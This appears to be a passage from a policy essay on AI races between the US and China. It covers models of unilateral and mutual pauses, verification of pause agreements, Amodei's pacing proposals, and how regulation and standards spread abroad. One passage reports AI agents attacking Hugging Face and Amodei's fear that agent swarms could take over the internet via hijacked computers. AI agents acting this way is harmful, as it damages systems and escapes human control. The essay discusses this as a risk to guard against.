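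Merging the laboratories or imposing a binding rule on all of them would reduce this pressure. Neither would remove the foreign rival, and a merged national laboratory might look more threatening from abroad.

The competitors in these models usually know how likely a disaster is, whereas real experts disagree widely. By the simplified calculation, a follower with an enmity of 0.5 and a 10% chance of winning should gamble only if the risk of disaster is below 10%. If the true risk is 20% but its advisers estimate 5%, it will gamble. With several competitors, the one with the most optimistic advisers is likely to move first, even if the average estimate is correct.

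Armstrong's model assumes that safety only slows a developer down, with each unit of safety reducing performance by one unit. But some real safety work benefits a developer enough that it would do the work even without a lead over its rivals. The models apply best to precautions that customers do not pay for, such as protecting weights from theft or delaying a release to test for dangerous abilities.

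States can compete by attacking each other's AI projects as well as by racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. In a single round they sabotage each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest even less stable, so a large lead might provoke an attack instead of giving the leader time to work on safety. If the model includes shared risks that build up over time, conditions for cooperation can emerge.

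A leader that rushes ahead also speeds up its rival, because its discoveries help the follower. The main models treat each side's progress as independent, so they overstate the lead gained by cutting safety. Safety methods can spread in the same way, and a leader that publishes them makes a reckless follower less dangerous, provided the follower does not respond by deploying a more capable system.

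## What happens when one country slows down alone

A country that slows its own AI developers faces the objection that a less careful rival will take the lead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the US led China by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces the argument through earlier speeches and company letters. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. A month later, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, partly on these grounds, but the ban never became law.

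The objection that slowing down alone helps rivals is even stronger against a complete stop. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI and said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Some people who want to slow down partly agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

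### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Whether a pause loses the lead depends on how the follower makes progress. In Gan's model it advances by *a* each month through its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G*. While the leader stands still, the gap therefore shrinks at a speed of *a* + δ*G*. Starting from *G*₀, it is after *t* months

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

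The follower catches up when this is zero, so e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. If *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ.

The gap is easiest to measure in months of progress at the leader's former pace. If the follower starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up, the initial gap is 6, and the formulas require *a* = 0.20 and δ = 0.13.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, as a share of the leader's old speed |
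|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes half the lead in under four months, but takes twice as long to close the other half because it has less left to copy.

If diffusion always supplied 80% of the follower's progress, catch-up time would be twice the lag. Given its measured lag of three to eight months, China would then take 6 to 16 months to catch up with the United States. If China copied nothing, it would take three to eight months. A pause would therefore lose the lead more slowly than the objection implies, but a pause of several years would lose it under any of these assumptions.

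Gan's full model lets both countries speed up as their compute grows and their AI systems help with research, but it probably makes the follower too weak. In the model, the follower's own research is worth only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, whereas China has about a seventh of America's compute. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so a country with a seventh of the leader's compute should manage about 37% of the leader's speed on its own, rather than the 13% in the model. Gan also ran stronger followers with the same six-month lag, and those runs suggest that a follower at 37% would catch up in about eight months.

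### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that only slows down keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader's new speed is ν, the gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ. With the same numbers as before:

| Leader's new speed | Gap it settles at | How long the leader could then halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.6 months |
| 10% | follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

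The leader stays ahead indefinitely as long as its research is faster than the follower's own, which here runs at 20% of the leader's old speed. But a slow leader has little time to react if something goes wrong.

In the full model, the threshold is the smallest share of its compute that the leader can spend on capability research and still keep its lead to the end. That share is about 0.85%, whereas a leader at full speed spends half. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower is so weak. If the follower had a seventh of the leader's compute and the same growth, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7%.

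### What a pause does to the risk

The model follows AI development from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader makes this progress in 18 months. The danger of a catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control, rises with capability and the speed of progress and falls as safety knowledge grows. A leader that pauses and moves its research compute to safety learns about safety more than twice as fast. By the model's formulas, twelve months of this cut the danger at every later stage to about a ninth.

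Gan calculates the probability of a catastrophe in either country under two assumptions about how the danger ends:

| What the countries do | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses 12 months, compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses 12 months, compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause 12 months, compute goes to safety | 27% | no figure |
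| Both pause 24 months, compute goes to safety | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, a one-sided pause is almost as good as a mutual pause of the same length, because the leader's own AI causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a race. How the leader uses the time matters much more than whether the follower also pauses. A mutual pause helps mainly because it can last longer. The follower overtakes the leader after twelve months of a one-sided pause, while a mutual pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3%.

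The first column assumes that whichever country finishes first can make the other's AI harmless, for instance through some defensive intervention. The second column drops that assumption, and its results are much less encouraging. The follower keeps its own poor precautions, so the leader's pause hardly helps. Sharing safety research does help. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% would fall to 47%.

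These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. They rest on the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leader's full-speed development alone carries a 75% risk. If that risk were 25%, a race would carry a 28% risk. If the whole process took 36 months instead of 18, the best one-sided pause would leave a 49% risk.

### Rules that help at home and hurt abroad

A rule can make the leader's own AI safer and still raise the total risk. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader slow down whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. This cuts the risk from the leader's AI alone from 75% to 65%, but with a racing follower, the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. An "R&D-model lag", which limits researchers to models from some months earlier, cuts the leader's risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

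Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable. The follower then catches up, with equally powerful systems but less safety knowledge, and both countries spend longer in the most dangerous stage.

Rules that spread the delay over the whole period do better. If the leader always spends 5% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety, the global risk is 41%. But that 5% would be below the 7% threshold for a stronger follower, so the United States might lose its lead under this rule. The leader could better protect its lead by taking the 25% for safety from compute that serves customers, without cutting capability research. The risk is then 57%, and the follower gets no closer than it would in a race.

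### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

During a mutual pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. So the longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly resumed research. In Gan's scenario, that time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

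Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. Cheating that is caught in time leads to a race, so it stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it in time. The shorter the window for catching it, the more intensive inspections must be to reach 32%. Each country gains 1.5 by avoiding a race, so neither will spend more than that on inspections. At Gan's assumed price, inspections exceed that limit when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

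| Change to the scenario | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower's own research is twice as strong | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

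For a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute, the date would be between month 2.5 and month 8. But worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing more slowly than Gan assumes, which should make the date later.

The month 18.9 date also depends on payoffs that fit poorly with the rest of the model, because they assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race rather than 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could hold from then until month 10.4. Gan also finds that a follower that cheats from the start still eventually loses the race, so it benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The exact date therefore means little, but the shrinking window is a more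 robust result, since it follows from growing compute and appears in every variant that has a window.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need much more time than this. It proposes a pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors who count chips, audit data centres and allow training only in audited clusters. To keep the pause going that long, the countries would probably need much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips.

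Counting chips would also be hard. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had more than twice the planned computing capacity of the data centre near Atlanta. A hidden stock of that size could be enough for a frontier training run.

### Restraint without inspectors

Rivals may also hold back without a treaty if racing is dangerous enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, more capable AI raises profits, but a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the firms pace themselves, their AI advances only as fast as safety research, so profits grow more slowly. Pacing together is more profitable than racing together if the risk avoided is greater than the growth given up. For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 5% a year and pacing by 2%, pacing would be better for both if the effective disaster risk were above 3% a year.

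Two competing firms race when risk is low, but racing is no longer stable when risk is high. At intermediate risk, each firm races or holds back depending on which it expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours restraint but does not rule out a race.

When the firms pace themselves, one may have to stop first. The leader runs ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then waits until its rival or the safety research catches up, while the follower keeps racing. If the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both stop. A one-sided pause can therefore be the first stage of a mutual one. This arrangement is harder to sustain when firms hide their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about profits, so a government that also valued its citizens' lives should hold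 back at lower levels of risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states, too, have a selfish reason to stop if a catastrophe would be bad enough. If it would be less bad, two rival states may both want to pause but not trust each other, or, as the objection predicts, a confident leading state may pause while the one behind keeps racing.

They think a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. In one American poll, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But in this model a pause lasts only if both governments are worried enough, and polls of Americans are little evidence of what leaders in Beijing fear.

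### Whether deregulation buys security

Abiri gives a different answer to the objection. Giving up safety rules in order to win, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", depends on three assumptions that Abiri rejects: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer overall. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can attract investment, and environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. A race without safeguards also makes it easier for adversaries to get tools for hacking, disinformation and biological weapons.

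If rivals soon catch up, a country gains little by rushing, but it also cannot pause for long without losing its lead. The claim that rules burden developers little is true only of some rules. Publishing a risk assessment or reporting an incident takes staff time, and the government's request to OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, drove out about a third of the apps in Google's store. Abiri's case is therefore persuasive for testing and disclosure, where the China objection is weak, but much less persuasive as a defence of a long pause.

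### Amodei's plan

The American debate in late 2026 was mostly about measures milder than a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities, but not a halt, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

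The September plan has three steps: evaluators inside the laboratories, common limits among democracies, and coordination with China and other authoritarian governments where possible. The evaluators matter most for verification because they can check whether a company keeps to a limit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

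Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

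Amodei's wait resembles the R&D-model lag that raised the global risk to 87% in Gan's model. That result is a warning, but the comparison is loose because Gan's rule applies the same lag throughout, while Amodei's covers only big improvements. Gan also assumes that China races regardless.

The United States is unlikely to lose its lead because of the wait alone. Suppose the wait had the same effect as a complete halt of 3.5 to 5 months. By the simple formula, a six-month gap would shrink to 3.2 months of progress after the shorter halt and 2.3 months after the longer one. The United States would then regain half of the lost ground within about five months of returning to full speed. With a three-month lag and the same 80% share of copying, a five-month halt would use up most of the six months available. If the lag were that short and China relied mainly on its own research, the United States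 could fall behind.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Anthropic has also argued for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Gan's results support the general idea. Halving diffusion gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up and, if the leader uses them for a longer pause, cuts the global risk from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. But chip controls and action against distillation would also protect Anthropic from competitors, and they could make China less willing to cooperate on the third step of the September plan.

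### Supporters and critics

Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the September call. A few months earlier, when Anthropic proposed a pause, a sceptic told Scientific American that Musk "would never slow down". Musk's support does not yet disprove this, because he can endorse a slowdown without slowing down. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November outline had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

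Sacks replied in September that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is true of each company separately, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait, but one company can't achieve much alone. In Gan's companion paper, three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule chosen in their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down only part of the way. Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors raise legal problems and need the government's support.

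Other critics think the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach extremely dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

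Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, that the American lead is much shorter than that, and that a deal with China is therefore probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research immediately to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's answer on China but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

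Lifland's order of events, which opens with a pause, is riskier than it looks. With Gan's inputs, the follower catches up with a pausing leader in about a year. The lead shrinks fastest in the first months, so the American negotiating position would weaken with each week of talks. Pausing first makes sense only if the pause is short or China responds quickly.

Diplomacy has started on a small scale. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing AI development through international coordination. IFP recommends using the US dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, and the Center for American Progress urged both countries to discuss slowing down at their September meeting. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline cannot show either government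 whether the other has stopped training.

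## Whose rules and standards spread

Even without a treaty, one country's rules can change how AI developers behave in another. A government can set conditions for selling in its market or for using the country's models or buying the country's chips. Companies there can give away models trained to follow domestic norms, and experts there can write technical standards that other countries adopt. These methods work less well when companies can avoid the rules.

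### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns:

1. A government decides whether to regulate. It may not bother if it expects little harm, if enforcement would cost too much, or if companies have "captured" it, so that its policy serves them instead of the public.
2. Each company then decides whether to comply or evade.
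3. The government tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its citizens.
4. A company that still objects can leave the market, as Google did in China instead of complying with censorship laws.

The game can end with no rules, with general compliance, with some companies complying while others evade, or with companies leaving. What companies expect in step 3 affects what they do in step 2. Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year in profit in the EU and has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Compliance would cost it €50 million a year. Evasion would cost nothing upfront but would risk a fine of up to €600 million under the AI Act.

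| What the developer expects if regulators catch it | Chance of detection above which it complies |
|---|---|
| EU: the largest fine | 8.3% |
| EU: the largest fine and a year without EU profits | 3.1% |
| California: one fine of $1 million | never |
| South Korea: the largest fine, about $20,000 | never |

At these costs, the Californian and South Korean fines alone would not be enough to make a developer comply. If it complied there, it would be to protect its reputation or, in South Korea, because the science ministry can order it to stop a violation. The developer would leave the EU only if compliance cost more than the €1 billion it earns there.

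Companies can legally avoid rules through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that lighter rules apply. Chinese companies did this by renting chips in Malaysia that US rules barred them from buying, until the United States extended its controls to these rentals in November 2026. China has also asserted authority beyond its borders. The AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into the deal.

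### When countries compete for companies

A government has less freedom to set rules if a company can threaten to move abroad. For example, if compliance costs a laboratory €50 million a year at home and €10 million abroad, moving would save it €200 million over five years. If the move itself costs €100 million, the government would have to cut the cost of compliance to €30 million a year to remove the financial gain from leaving. Lancieri and colleagues see the US executive order of January 2025, which repealed several safety and transparency requirements, as a possible invitation to companies to move.

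This pressure mostly affects rules that depend on where a company works, such as copyright law on training, and has much less effect on rules that depend on where it sells. The AI Act covers models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, so a laboratory that moves from Paris to San Francisco but keeps its French customers must still comply with the Act.

Companies can also change a rule without relocating. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral partly did this in the EU, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to block enforcement of the GDPR. The claim about Ireland seems overstated, because the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and later got it to pause AI training on Europeans' posts for almost a year.

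*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes four possible results when many countries are involved. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion. They may harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for international mergers. One powerful market may in effect set the rules for everybody, or each country may insist on its own system, so that companies have to build separate products. The paper's argument centres on the trade-off that different rules let companies shop around for the ones that suit them, but closing every loophole splits the market.

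Lancieri and colleagues expected fragmentation, with cooperation inside groups of allied countries, and thought EU rules were unlikely to become the global standard soon. Since then, the United States and China have each gathered a group of partners, which fits the prediction. Smaller agreements are still possible. For example, New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

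### Market size and the Brussels effect

In the Brussels effect, EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. The law professor Anu Bradford, who coined the term, lists five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rule strict. The rule must also protect something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and separate versions of the product must be expensive to make.

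AI meets the last condition only in part. A second charging port means another production line, but a chatbot can show a notice to Europeans and hide it from everyone else. The AI Act's duties therefore differ in how far they are likely to spread:

| EU duty | Can a developer limit it to Europe? | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for systemic risks | Hardly, since it usually sells the same weights everywhere | Wide |
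| Respecting opt-outs from training data | Only by training a separate model | Fairly wide, if the EU enforces it |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Yes, with a setting | Narrow |
| Sending documents to the Commission | Yes | Narrow |

Even where an EU duty applies worldwide, it may not have changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, were already testing for severe risks before the AI Act required it.

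Nobody seems to have measured a Brussels effect for the AI Act, but a 2023 GDPR case suggests how one might work. To bring ChatGPT back to Italy after the privacy authority's order, OpenAI asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave Europeans a form to object to training on their data. The same week, it let users everywhere switch off their chat history, which also kept those chats out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that this option came from months of earlier work, not the Italian ban. So the changes OpenAI made for the regulator applied only in Europe, and the worldwide change may have had another cause.

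Some companies have responded to EU law by withholding products as well as delaying them, and the law cannot improve products that are kept out of the market. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 did not allow European companies and residents to use the versions that process images, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them.

EU law also spreads when other governments copy it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for instance, is similar in form to the EU's AI Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the GDPR has become a model for data protection laws abroad and that the AI Act is having a similar effect. It also cites critics who doubt that European rules suit poorer countries, which have different social norms and fewer officials to enforce the rules.

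African governments have borrowed selectively from the EU's AI Act. The African Union's 2024 strategy shares some language with the Act but sorts risks differently. It has a category for environmental harm, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, and another for risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. One of the Nigerian bills that Okolo and Raji examine requires risk assessments but has no equivalent of the EU's risk levels. The strategy is not binding, and the bill was still before parliament when they wrote, so neither had yet changed what developers must do.

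### Conditions on chips and models

A country that controls a scarce input can change foreign companies' behaviour faster than one with a large market can. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, which worried the US government. In December 2023 its chief executive said that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips, and its investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

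The threat worked because G42 had no good alternative. Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so a country that loses access to Nvidia's chips would struggle to replace them. American leverage should shrink if Chinese factories eventually produce enough for export.

This kind of pressure is harder to apply to the whole world at once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that gave 18 allies unrestricted access to chips and set quotas for more than 140 other countries. American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half their compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country with a quota, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy*. Seventeen EU members were in the quota group, and Poland's digital minister complained that Washington was failing to recognise a loyal ally. The Wilson Center predicted that quotas would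 push countries towards China, but this was never tested because the Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, just before most of its requirements took effect.

Cutting off access to models without warning has already damaged trust and given customers a reason to look for other suppliers. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, companies and governments abroad lost tools they were using. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that this strengthened an existing wish for independence from American technology. At a Brookings meeting in July, participants said many partners in a US-led technology initiative wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

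### The American export programme

The United States now also tries to attract buyers. An executive order of July 2025 required the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI, with hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration, the branch of the department that runs the programme, says the aim is for the world's AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards, and values".

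The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the programme's conditions. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. A package cannot include an open-weight model from a developer in a "country of concern" such as China, and the group selling it cannot use subcontractors or local partners from such a country. The department also considers whether the security measures match American standards, such as the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or comparable standards that suit the buyer's market. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models, but only for a package in its own country.

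Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named 33 winning groups in what was by then called the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies among the 33 groups, because several companies lead more than one. The winners get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing, but no guarantee of a licence or a sale. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a second phase opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and do not offer a full package.

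The programme could spread American security standards through contracts, without any foreign parliament voting on them. But the conditions apply only to the package, so a country could buy an American system for its hospitals and run a Chinese model in its schools. The programme also might not change much, because the US government risks approving deals that companies would have made anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. It is too early to identify a buyer that has changed its conduct.

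### Defaults in cheap models

A country can also spread its norms through the models its companies give away. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* cites a RAND study in which the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. The gains were largest in developing countries.

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot at home has to train its model to give politically acceptable answers. If it publishes the same weights, foreign users get a model with the same training. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Capelouto describes a test in which Beijing's view of Taiwan's chip industry appeared in the answers of a DeepSeek-based assistant for semiconductor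 policy. An official who asks such an assistant about trade may not notice this influence on its answers.

But users can remove this training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. The China analyst Samm Sacks, whom Capelouto quotes, says some Chinese models used abroad already answer questions that they would refuse in China. Foreigners cannot retrain closed American models in this way, and those models have built-in tendencies too. China's content rules have changed what some foreigners read, but only those who use unmodified models, and no foreign government has had to adopt the rules.

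Weak safeguards spread in the same way. A hospital or bank that downloads an open model gets whatever protection against misuse the developer included, and most customers probably add little. Weak safeguards may matter more than the political answers, because a user who wants to attack someone has no reason to strengthen the safeguards.

Capelouto compares the spread of Chinese AI to that of Chinese solar panels and electric cars, whose suppliers used low prices to gain lasting influence over industry standards. The comparison is limited because a company can replace a model much more easily than a power plant, though switching gets harder once a country has adapted a model to its language and trained officials to use it. Several governments are trying to avoid committing to one supplier. Tanzania is developing a national model that start-ups can build using Chinese or American models, and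 Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

### Writing the standards

A technical standard describes in detail how to build, test or manage something. ISO and IEC, two private international bodies, have a joint committee for AI in which each participating country's standards organisation has one vote. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, requires organisations that adopt it to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. The standard covers how a company manages AI and does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

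ISO/IEC standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them. But World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that helps write a standard can therefore influence laws in countries where it has no other power.

Governments are the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, but companies can help draft its standards. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries have since adopted. Adoption makes it easier for Chinese suppliers to meet a government's requirements, but we don't know whether it also changed how police use the cameras. China also led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making countries backed. These rules will probably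 affect conduct more directly, because many governments check a car model against UN rules before allowing its sale.

The EU needs standards to make its AI Act work. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so developers use the code of practice, which does not give them that presumption.

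### Who attends and who has a say

The UN's new AI forums include more countries than any others but have the least power. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

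Governments discussed the report in Geneva a few days later. More than 170 countries sent representatives, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that this cannot bind the United States or China but argues that it could help other countries make their rules compatible. The General Assembly has so far approved only one more meeting of the dialogue.

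China sent a large delegation to Geneva that week, while the heads of the American frontier laboratories and prominent Trump administration officials stayed away. But Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented, and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon joined a new ITU commission on access to AI.

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But participants at the Brookings meeting noted that few African countries and no Western ones had signed. They thought WAICO was more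 about optics than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models.

Pax Silica, the American counterpart, deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and Argentina, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Several people at the Brookings meeting asked what it offers its members, since it has no public plan and little money relative to its ambitions.

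| Body | Who takes part | Who is absent or weak | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee | National standards bodies | Countries that cannot pay for experts | Nothing, until a law or contract uses a standard |
| ITU | Governments and companies | American frontier laboratories' leaders, at the 2026 summit | Nothing, until a government adopts a standard |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; over 170 countries | Prominent US officials | Nothing |
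| WAICO | 29 countries | The West and most of Africa | No published rules for developers |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | China | Nothing; its declaration is not binding |

These groups are not yet closed blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. In September, G20 innovation ministers agreed on a statement about emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the start of an American response to WAICO, although China also supported it.

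Poorer countries have seats in the UN but little to bargain with. Chatham House points out that their dependence on systems they neither build nor control also limits their influence on standards. Okolo and Raji describe how the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, spread without the involvement of most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. To influence a standard, a country needs to send people to meetings and have engineers who can follow the draft for years, but the best-paid engineers often work abroad or for the companies whose products the standard covers.

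In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments put help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. The governments' priority is understandable when only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. A forum can therefore invite everyone and still spend most of its time on risks that many members consider less urgent than having no access.

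Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries could agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A small developer could then use much of the same paperwork in several markets. Countries can also pool resources, as in Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners. Both approaches would make it cheaper for these countries to take part, though without giving them a veto over a frontier model.

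### Do strict rules gain or lose influence?

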